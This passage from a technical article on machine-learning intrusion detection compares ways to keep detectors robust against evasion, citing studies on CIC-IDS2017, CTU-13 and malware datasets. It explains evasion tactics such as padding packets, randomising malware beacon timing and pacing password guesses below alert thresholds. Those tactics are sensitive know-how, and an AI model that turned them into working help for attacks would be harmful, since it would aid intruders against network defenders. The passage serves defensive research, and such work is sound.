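Port scans fall in between. Many probes reach closed ports, where the target refuses the connection or doesn't answer. Benign clients' connections fail this way less often, so failed connections still help a detector that ignores speed. A probe that reaches an open port may look like a connection that a user abandoned, and in that case the detector needs a count of the other ports the same machine tried.

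A single F1 score for a whole dataset can hide such gaps. If floods make up 95% of the attack flows and password guessing 1%, missing every password-guessing flow lowers the overall detection rate by only one percentage point.

### Swapping one feature for another

An attacker can also evade a smaller feature set by replacing the behaviour it measures with something equivalent. Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) note that existing work describes feature selection as a possible weakness against evasion, although the title of their paper, *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, presents it as a mitigation.

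Spam gives a simple example of how the weakness can arise. A filter raises an alert when a message scores above 0.5, and it has learned these weights:

| Word | Weight, full filter | Weight, reduced filter |
|---|---|---|
| cheap | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| inexpensive | 0.9 | not used |
| low-cost | 0.9 | not used |

Most spam in the training data contained the word "cheap", so ordinary feature selection kept that word and dropped its rarer synonyms. If a spammer replaces "cheap" with "inexpensive", the full filter's score falls from 1.0 to 0.9, which still triggers an alert, but the reduced filter's score falls to zero. The two filters would have nearly the same accuracy on the training data, because few spammers had yet made the swap.

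Someone stealing data can send it out in several ways. Suppose a detector has separate features for bytes sent by web upload, email and file transfer, and all the thefts in its training data used web uploads. Feature selection may keep only the web upload feature. A thief could then send 900 megabytes by email without changing that feature's value.

Keeping all three counts helps, but separate limits still leave a gap. If the detector flags more than 500 megabytes in any one of them, the thief can send 300 megabytes by each route. A better feature adds the interchangeable routes together:

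$$x_E=\sum_{i\in E}x_i,$$

where $E$ is the set of routes. Moving data between them changes the individual counts but leaves $x_E$ at 900. The sum works for the same reason as canonicalisation, which gives equivalent requests the same features. It also discards information, since a 900-megabyte file transfer might be a normal backup while the same amount by email would be strange. A detector can keep the separate counts alongside the total.

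Removing features because an attacker controls them carries less of this risk than removing them because they are redundant, provided the team removes whole groups. But attackers can also change features that seem fixed by attacking a different service. The destination port and service have a perturb-ability score of 0, because changing them would break the connection or defeat the attack. Yet if a company's employees use the same password for webmail and remote login, an attacker who wants a valid password can guess at either service. Switching between them changes the port, the service and the size of the server's replies, and the attacker can still find a valid password.

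The rating is right for an attacker who needs one particular service, but an attacker who needs any valid password can target a different service. A test that alters recorded flows won't find this option, because it starts from a connection whose destination the attacker has already chosen. The tester has to ask which other connections would achieve the same goal.

### Shortcuts among the remaining features

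Many features that score low for perturb-ability identify a machine or a service. In a public dataset, they can also identify the researchers' test set-up.

Imagine a dataset in which every attack machine runs the same operating system and announces an initial window of 29,200 bytes, while no benign machine does. A model that raises an alert whenever it sees that value detects every attack with no false alarms, and attackers can't evade it by adding padding or delay. But if 40% of the benign clients on another network run that operating system and the attackers use a different one, the same rule flags 40% of benign traffic and detects no attacks. Neither the original accuracy test nor the evasion test would reveal this problem.

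Removing controllable features from the botnet dataset CTU-13 can leave a model with fields that could identify the infected machines or the hours when the malware was running. Apruzzese and colleagues infer that the dataset's creators exported sixteen fields per flow. Dropping duration, packet count and the two byte counts leaves twelve. Six of these are the identifying fields, namely addresses, ports, and start and end times. The other six are flags, protocol, direction, connection state and a type-of-service field for each side. A model trained on all twelve would also still have access to duration, which is the end time minus the start time.

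Controllable features can be shortcuts too. The same group's random forests for CTU-13 each specialised in one botnet family, and tiny changes to single features affected them very differently.

| Botnet family | Detected originally | Two seconds longer | Two more bytes sent | Two more packets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rbot | 99.9% | 99.2% | 84.1% | 19.0% |
| Menti | 99.7% | 98.7% | 4.5% | 75.2% |
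| Murlo | 98.4% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 96.5% |

(These tests edited the flow records and recalculated the features that depend on the edited ones.)

Adding two bytes hardly changes what Menti does, but it hid nearly all of Menti's flows from the detector. The model had probably learned the almost exact size of the messages that one sample of the malware sent. A new version with slightly longer messages could escape detection even if nobody intended it to.

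The measured drop in detection can therefore overstate the effect of removing features. When a team removes byte counts, some of the detection the model loses may have depended on the exact message sizes in the recordings, and the model would have lost it on new traffic anyway. The measured drop can also understate the effect, because a model that loses nothing may have replaced size and timing with features that reveal which machines the researchers used for attacks. A before-and-after comparison on one dataset can't show whether either error has occurred.

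### Corrections to the CIC datasets

Errors in the data can also inflate results. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* recounts that Engelen and colleagues found systematic mistakes in how the flows in CIC-IDS2017 were built and labeled. Liu and colleagues then measured how common such errors were in several datasets and released improved versions. Lanvin and colleagues found that the errors substantially changed reported detection performance.

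Mistakes in building flows can create patterns that have nothing to do with an attack. For example, if an extractor ends a flow before the connection closes, the last few packets become a separate, very short flow. If that fragment is labelled as an attack, the model can score well by recognising fragments.

Zaro cleaned the improved release further before using it. The study relabelled merely attempted attacks as benign, as the dataset's creators recommend, and dropped addresses, ports, timestamps and flow identifiers. It then removed exact duplicates and records that appeared under more than one label, a total of 384,774 flows, or 18% of those remaining. Duplicates matter because a random split can put one copy in the training data and another in the test data, so a model can score well by memorising.

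Even after this cleaning, all four of Zaro's models detected nearly every known attack, so addresses and ports can't be the only reason for near-perfect scores. Because of the random split, Zaro treats these results as an upper limit on performance in the field rather than an estimate of it.

When Zaro split the traffic by time instead, the random forest detected 99.5% of known attacks, XGBoost 99.8% and the convolutional network 96.2%. False-positive rates rose to 1.4–1.6%, although the traffic was recorded on the same network over the same five days. The test still used the same machines and much of the same software, so it couldn't show whether a model had learned to recognise them.

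### Testing on a second network

A stronger test trains the detector on one network and measures it on another. Zaro notes that earlier tests of this kind exposed large drops in performance. To find out what removing features has done, a team needs to test the full and reduced detectors side by side:

1. Record both networks with the same extractor and settings, and include the same attack types. Otherwise, differences in flow timeouts or byte counts may look like a failure of the detector.
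2. Remove addresses, ports, timestamps and flow identifiers from both. Check that no combination of the remaining fields restores something the team meant to remove.
3. Train the full and reduced detectors on the first network. Test both on later traffic from that network and on traffic from the second.
4. Report results with the original alert threshold and again with a threshold set on separate benign traffic from the second network. The first shows what would happen if the team moved the detector unchanged. The second shows whether it can still separate attacks from benign traffic after recalibration.

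The pattern of results narrows down the explanation. A detector "holds" if it performs well on both networks and "drops" if it performs well only on the first.

| Full detector | Reduced detector | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| holds | holds | the remaining features contain enough evidence for these attacks |
| holds | drops | removal made the model depend on features specific to the first network |
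| drops | holds | the removed features included shortcuts |
| drops | drops | both models use shortcuts, or the networks differ too much |

A model can perform worse on a new network without having used a shortcut. One company may run large backups every night while another has mostly web traffic, so a model can learn something true about the first that doesn't apply to the second.

Two more recordings can help separate these explanations. In the first, the team uses the attack machines for ordinary browsing. If the detector flags this traffic, it has probably learned to recognise the machines. In the second, the team repeats the attack from a different operating system. If detection drops sharply while the requests, speed and target stay the same, the model depends on the sender's software.

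CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 share a feature extractor, so training on one and testing on the other might not expose a shortcut created by that extractor or by attack software common to both datasets. Data from a different organisation, with features extracted again from the packets, would be a harder test.

### What an attack can't give up

How controllable a feature is depends on the attack. The linear model gave each feature $i$ a single cost per unit, $c_i$. A better version needs a separate cost $c_{i,a}$ for each attack $a$, including any loss in the attack's effectiveness. For example, sending more slowly may delay a password guesser by only a few minutes, but it makes a flood much less effective.

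How much detection a team loses by removing a feature also depends on where the detector measures it. Suppose a web server fails at 10,000 requests per second. An attacker can send 1,000 per second from each of ten machines, or ten per second from each of a thousand. Using more machines makes the rate per machine look normal, but the total reaching the server still has to be 10,000. A team that removes sending rate because attackers can change it should therefore consider keeping the total rate at the server.

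Other attacks have similar requirements:

| Attack | What it needs | Measurement that is harder to avoid | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | enough traffic to overload the target | total traffic reaching the server | use more machines to lower the rate from each |
| Port scan | replies from many ports or machines | different ports and machines contacted over hours | scan more slowly or check fewer ports |
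| Password guessing | many attempts | failed logins across the whole server | wait longer or try only likely passwords |
| Data theft | a certain amount of data sent out | total bytes leaving over days, by any route | compress the data, steal less or wait |

These measurements are harder to evade because they reflect what the attack must accomplish, regardless of which packets it uses. They also include more benign activity, which limits how low the alert threshold can be set.

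The login server averages 20 benign login failures per hour. If the detector raises an alert above 40, an attacker can make about 20 wrong guesses per hour without triggering it, however many machines the guesses come from. Trying 10,000 passwords would take 500 hours, or about three weeks, but an attacker with a list of 60 likely passwords would finish in three hours.

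## Keeping controllable features while limiting their influence

A team can stop attackers from exploiting a feature without removing it. It can restrict what the model learns from the feature, train the model on the changes an attacker is likely to make, or measure the same behaviour in a way that is harder for them to change. These methods keep some of the evidence that would be lost by removing the feature, which matters most for detecting floods, scans and password guessing.

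### Monotone models

Padding and extra packets only add traffic. In a monotone model, the score $f$ never falls when a feature rises, so $f(x)\le f(x')$ if every feature in $x'$ is at least as large as in $x$. An attacker who can only raise the features therefore can't turn an alert into a benign result, however well they know the model.

Suppose a detector uses the number of forward packets, $m$, and the forward bytes, $F$, and raises an alert when the score is above zero. Attacks in the training data send many packets with little in them, so an ordinary linear model might learn

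$$s=0.1m-0.001F-1.$$

An attack with 40 packets and 2,000 bytes scores 1. Adding 1,500 bytes of padding lowers the score to −0.5, so the detector classifies the attack as benign. A monotone model can't give $F$ a negative weight, so it might give $F$ zero weight and learn $s=0.1m-3$. The attack then scores 1 with or without the padding, and extra packets only raise the score.

The monotone constraint causes more false alarms. A benign upload with 40 packets and 10,000 bytes scores −7 in the ordinary model but 1 in the monotone one. Better weights can't fix this, because any monotone model that flags the attack must also flag every flow with at least 40 packets and 2,000 bytes. The constraint also prevents the model from learning that small flows are suspicious.

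*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) describes two ways to guarantee robustness. A designer can use any classifier with only features that are hard to change, or a monotone classifier with only features whose values the attacker can't lower. Few traffic features meet the second condition once the attacker can choose among several techniques.

| Forward feature | Padding | Splitting packets | Extra packets | Delay |
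|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total bytes | up | same or up | up | same |
| Packet count | same | up | up | same |
| Duration | same | same or up | same or up | up |
| Maximum packet size | same or up | same or down | same or up | same |
| Mean packet size | up | down | up or down | same |
| Packets per second | same | up | up or down | down |

Only the first three never decrease. Histogram counts, which record the number of packets in each size range, usually can decrease too, because padding moves a packet from one range to another. Counting packets of *at least* 100 bytes solves that problem, but splitting packets can still lower the count.

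Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, tested the idea on more than a million executable files. They dropped yes/no features that an attacker could easily change in both directions, such as the network addresses a program contacts. They rewrote others so that an attacker could easily change them only from 0 to 1. For example, an attacker can remove a trusted company's signature but can't add one, so they set that feature to 1 when the signature was missing. They also merged two ways of importing a software library into one feature, because an attacker can easily swap one for the other.

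On average over five test dates, an ordinary model with all the features detected 74.6% of malware at a false-positive rate of 0.9%, while the monotone model detected 61.9% at 1.0%. Incer and colleagues call this loss of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. The loss includes the effect of dropping features, so the monotone constraint alone may have lowered detection by less.

They recovered most of the loss by running both models and raising an alert if either flagged a file. One such pair detected 73% of malware at a false-positive rate of about 1%. The monotone model detected 56% by itself, and an attacker could not hide those files by adding to them. Only the ordinary model detected the other 17%, and an attacker might still evade it.

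In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) argue that earlier monotone detectors perform worse because benign features can't count as evidence. They try to avoid this loss altogether with MalSets, an Android detector that converts each feature of an app into a row of numbers, keeps the largest number in each position across the rows, and passes the result to a monotone model. The conversion doesn't have to be monotone, so it can learn complicated patterns.

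A simplified example shows why keeping the maximum helps. Suppose one feature contributes 0.9 towards "malware" and an attacker adds four benign ones that contribute −0.3 each. The sum falls from 0.9 to −0.3, but the maximum stays at 0.9. In a test covering 30 months of apps, none of five families of attack evaded MalSets, and it had the highest F1 under attack. Herzog and colleagues leave out attacks that remove or disguise features. Microsoft describes the same limit for monotone malware models, which an attacker can evade only by removing malicious features.

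*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the idea to the log of a running program, where each new line can only raise the probability of malware. A network detector could score an unfinished flow the same way. The flow's totals grow with every packet, so later packets would never cancel an early alert.

These results all concern software. In network traffic, an attacker can lower each flow's totals by splitting the attack among more connections, so a monotone detector needs totals across connections as well as within each one.

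### Training with a different cost for each change

A monotone model treats lowering a feature as impossible and raising it as free. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* allows for cases in between. An expert rates the cost of raising and lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. The ratings give each feature value $x_j$ a range that the attacker can reach,

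$$[x_j-l_j,\;x_j+h_j],$$

where a higher cost means a smaller $l_j$ or $h_j$.

The method uses these ranges while building the decision trees. A tree grows by repeatedly choosing a feature and a threshold that separate attacks from benign traffic. For each possible threshold, this method finds the examples close enough to cross it and puts each one on whichever side makes the separation worse. It then picks the threshold that still separates best.

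Suppose three attacks have mean packet sizes of 50, 60 and 70 bytes, and three benign flows have means of 80, 120 and 130 bytes. The attacker can raise each attack's mean by up to 30 bytes, but the benign flows don't change. The tree flags every flow whose mean is below its threshold.

| Threshold | Correct without padding | Correct with padding |
|---|---|---|
| 75 bytes | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| 110 bytes | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

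Ordinary training picks a threshold of 75 bytes, and cost-aware training picks 110. The 110-byte threshold is better and keeps the controllable feature useful, but it produces one false alarm. If another feature separated the flows equally well and the attacker could barely change it, the tree would split on that feature instead.

The study's security test used spam links on Twitter rather than network traffic. Its best model raised the total cost of evasion by a factor of 10.6 compared with ordinary training. The simulated attacker knew the whole model and used an exact search to find the evasion with the lowest total cost. But the costs in the search and the ranges in training came from the same ratings. If an expert had rated an easy change as hard, the mistake would have affected both the model and the test.

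Wider ranges generally lowered accuracy and raised the false-positive rate, and they didn't always make evasion harder. The researchers also tested the training method on general datasets, using the same range for every feature. On one genetics dataset, the average change needed to evade the boosted trees almost doubled, but the false-positive rate rose from 2.6% to 7.4%. On another dataset, a robust random forest reached 92% accuracy mostly by predicting the more common class, which was correct about 90% of the time.

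The simple version of the method also suits traffic poorly because it gives each feature a separate range. Padding changes the total, mean and maximum packet size together, so the combined ranges include records that no traffic could produce. Training the detector to resist these impossible changes may make it miss more attacks. The training also gives too little protection if a side effect of the attacker's change moves a feature outside its range.

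### Adversarial training restricted to possible traffic

Altered attacks are more useful for adversarial training if the alterations resemble changes to real traffic. *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2024) describes a program that adjusts edited records to achieve this. It leaves some features fixed, keeps others within valid ranges, and changes related features together, using equations where one feature determines another.

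*Reliable Feature Selection for Adversarially Robust Cyber-Attack Detection* (Vitorino, Silva and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of training on detectors that kept their timing features. On four datasets, it compared a set of 24 timing features with a set of 22 or 26 features that five statistical methods had ranked as useful. Many features in the second set also described gaps and idle times.

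A2PM, the program that altered the attacks, learns which values and combinations occur in each class of traffic and keeps its changes within those patterns. For training, it added one copy of each attack with a single feature changed. For the test, it altered the attacks in up to 15 rounds aimed at each model.

The table gives the range of detection rates across four tree-based models, before and after those changes.

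| Dataset and features | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017, timing | 88–89% → under 0.1% | 74–78% → 60–77% |
| CIC-IDS2017, selected | 98% → 8–46% | 96–98% → 96–98% |
| Corrected CIC-IDS2017, timing | 99.8–99.9% → about 0.1% or less | 99.2–99.9% → 86–99.6% |
| Corrected CIC-IDS2017, selected | almost 100% → 0.5–13% | almost 100% → 91–99.5% |
| HIKARI21, either set | 14–25% → almost 0% | 0–3% → 0–2% |
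| Newer HIKARI, timing | 72% → 0–15% | 72% → 16–69% |
| Newer HIKARI, selected | 74% → 5–51% | 74% → 73–74% |

(HIKARI21 contains encrypted traffic recorded in 2021, and its authors later released a version with more attack variations.)

Except on HIKARI21, adversarial training prevented much of the loss while keeping the timing features. The selected features often helped too. This may be partly because they include some that are harder to change, such as the destination port and the size of the server's replies, so the gain doesn't come entirely from better use of timing.

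Adversarial training sometimes made the models worse at detecting unaltered attacks. On the original CIC-IDS2017 with timing features, detection of these attacks fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, while the false-positive rate fell from almost 3% to below 0.4%. Part of that change may come from a stricter alert threshold. On HIKARI21, the adversarially trained models flagged almost nothing but were 93% accurate because about 93% of the flows were benign.

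Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, can also mislead. On the newer HIKARI data, one ordinary model detected only 0.17% of the altered attacks but kept a precision of 58% because it also raised very few false alarms. Vitorino and colleagues mistakenly took the 58% as a sign that the model still caught more than half of the attacks.

Because A2PM made both the training and test records, the results may not carry over to other changes. The 15 rounds of changes were more demanding than the single change used in training, but they followed the same learned patterns. Vitorino and colleagues also edited records rather than packets. A combination of values common in a dataset may still be wrong for the particular attack.

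Other researchers have changed the training procedure rather than the features. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (Nasir, Javed and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an altered record changes the values inside each layer of a neural network. Its method, LARAR, penalizes large changes and learns a separate weight for each layer.

| Training method, UNSW-NB15 | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, step-by-step attack | Training time per pass |
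|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 8.9% | 1.2 minutes |
| Adversarial | 94.9% | 28.7% | 2.8 minutes |
| LARAR | 95.0% | 33.2% | 3.3 minutes |

LARAR still misclassified two thirds of the altered records. The attack could change every feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations, including features an intruder can't control, and it altered benign records too. LARAR's accuracy on these records therefore doesn't measure its detection rate against a realistic attacker.

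The weights also raise doubts about why LARAR worked. Both started at 1 and ended near −19. A negative weight turns the penalty in the published formula into a reward for larger changes inside the network. The changes shrank during training anyway, so other parts of the method, such as its direct penalty on changes in the last hidden layer, may explain the improvement.

### What a robustness certificate covers

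The evidence that adversarial training works depends on the attacks used to test it, because a better attack may still succeed. A certificate proves that no change to a particular flow within stated limits can alter the model's classification of it. The exact search in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* proved this for nearly all the flows it tested on the tree models.

Monotone models provide another kind of certificate, which holds however much the attacker adds. A third method, randomised smoothing, works with almost any model. The detector makes many copies of a flow, adds random noise to each, and uses the model's most common prediction. If the majority is large enough, a small change to the original flow can't alter the result.

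For noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a model that labels a share $p$ of the noisy copies as attacks, the certified distance is

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts the share into a number of standard deviations. Suppose the detector adds noise of 20 bytes to each packet size and labels 90% of the copies as attacks. Then $R=20\times1.28$, or about 26 bytes. This limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker who pads four packets by 10 bytes each makes a change of $\sqrt{4\times10^2}=20$ bytes, which the certificate covers.

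The earlier padding example added 100 bytes to each of four packets, a change of 200 bytes. Covering that change with the same majority would require noise of about 156 bytes, although the original packets were only 60 bytes long. That much noise would hide most of the differences in packet size that the detector needs. A certificate can therefore be correct but too small to cover changes that an attacker can easily make.

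The certificate also covers only the kinds of change that its mathematics models. If it is based on adding noise to packet sizes, it doesn't cover delays or extra packets. CertTA, a method published in 2025, extends smoothing to combinations of padding, delays and inserted packets. Even so, a certificate doesn't show that the detector's label is correct. If the detector labels an attack benign, smoothing may certify that mistake.

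Smoothing also makes the detector slower. If it classifies 1,000 noisy copies of each flow, a network that produces 500 flows per second requires 500,000 model decisions per second. A team could smooth only the flows near the alert threshold, but then the proof would also have to cover how those flows are selected. Otherwise, an attacker might change a flow so that it isn't selected for smoothing.

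### Measurements across hosts and over time

Measuring traffic differently can sometimes produce a feature that is hard for an attacker to change, which training can't do. Suppose 30 infected laptops each contact the same control server. The malware can pad every message and vary the time between messages, but the detector can still detect that 30 machines contact a server that no other machine on the network uses. To hide that pattern, the attacker must add servers or give up some of the infected laptops.

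HyperVision, a detector published in 2023, looks for this sort of evidence by building a graph of the interactions between flows, in which each machine is a point and traffic connects the points. Benign software can produce similar patterns, for instance when 30 laptops start using a new update server, so the graph alone doesn't prove an attack.

The Twitter study's cost ratings fit this reasoning. The study rates removing hashtags from spam as practically free. Changing how many domains share the computers behind the spam pages is among the most expensive changes, because spammers save money by reusing those computers. In Incer and colleagues' monotone malware model, the trees most often used a reputation score based on how many other users had run the program. That score improves only after the program spreads to more machines, so an attacker can't improve it by editing the file.

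Some long-term patterns are easier to change. A frequency analysis measures how closely events follow a regular cycle. Suppose malware contacts its server 144 times a day, exactly ten minutes apart. Its score for a ten-minute cycle is 144, but if the attacker randomizes the contact times, the score falls to about 12.

| How the malware chooses its times | Typical score |
|---|---|
| Exactly every ten minutes | 144 |
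| Up to three minutes before or after each ten-minute mark | 73 |
| A random wait of 7 to 13 minutes after each contact | 21 |
| Random times throughout the day | 12 |

Individual gaps vary more in the second case than in the third, but the malware keeps returning to the same schedule, so the cycle remains visible. In the third case, the variations add up and the pattern nearly disappears. The attacker can choose the irregular schedule with almost no effort.

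Whisper, a detector published in 2021, applies frequency analysis to sequences of packet features. It can use the order of packets, which a mean and standard deviation discard. An attacker therefore gains less from simply changing the average, but still controls much of the sequence.

Ordinary flow features had a modest advantage in tests, but the attack that Han and colleagues used altered individual packets and wasn't designed for flow-level features. A better-adapted attack might shrink that advantage. Combining more packets into one number doesn't help much if the same attacker controls all of them. Evidence from several machines is more useful when the attacker would have to pay for each extra machine or accept a weaker attack.

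The detector must also monitor the relevant machines, store their past traffic, and wait for the pattern to appear. A detector that takes a day to identify a control server may be useful against an intruder who stays for weeks, but not against someone who steals a file in ten minutes.

### How these methods compare with removal

The figures below come from different tasks, so they indicate the kind of trade-off rather than a ranking.

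| Method | Detection of undisguised attacks | Protection against evasion | Computing cost | What the attacker may know or do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove controllable features | from almost no loss to 40 percentage points | complete for changes that affect only removed features | retraining, then a smaller model | may know everything, but can't change the remaining features |
| Monotone model | 13 points lower alone, about 1 lower in combination (malware) | complete for any amount of adding | similar to ordinary trees; two models if combined | may know everything, but can't lower a feature |
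| Cost-aware trees | accuracy generally falls as the ranges widen | 10.6 times the evasion cost in the best case (spam) | extra work in training only | may know everything, but the cost ratings must be right |
| Adversarial training | from almost no loss to 14 points, or near-total failure on HIKARI21 | detection under attack from 0% to 99.6% | altered records and longer training | may query or know the model, but uses changes similar to those in training |
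| Smoothing | falls as the noise increases | proven within a set distance | many model decisions per flow | may know everything, but stays within the distance |
| Measurements across hosts and time | depends on how common the pattern is in benign traffic | depends on what extra machines, servers or time cost | memory, wider monitoring and delay | may know everything, but can't cheaply add machines or slow down |

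Removing controllable features gives the clearest protection when the team has rated the features correctly, and it makes the detector simpler. Limiting their influence instead is more attractive when removal would make the detector miss a type of attack entirely, as it can with password guessing, or when the attacker can change a feature in only one direction.

Some of the methods work better together. A monotone model benefits from a count of failed logins across a whole server, because the attacker can't lower that count by spreading guesses over more connections or machines. The attacker can still guess more slowly, so the model needs counts over several periods. If it alerts at 40 failures in an hour or 200 in a day, an attacker who makes 20 guesses an hour stays under the hourly threshold but reaches the daily one after ten hours, or sooner if there are also benign failures.

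Cost-aware or adversarial training may not be worth the effort if the ordinary model already withstands realistic changes. For Zaro's tree models, such training could have raised detection by at most 0.3 percentage points under the smaller limit on changes, and it would not have helped XGBoost recognise unfamiliar port scans.
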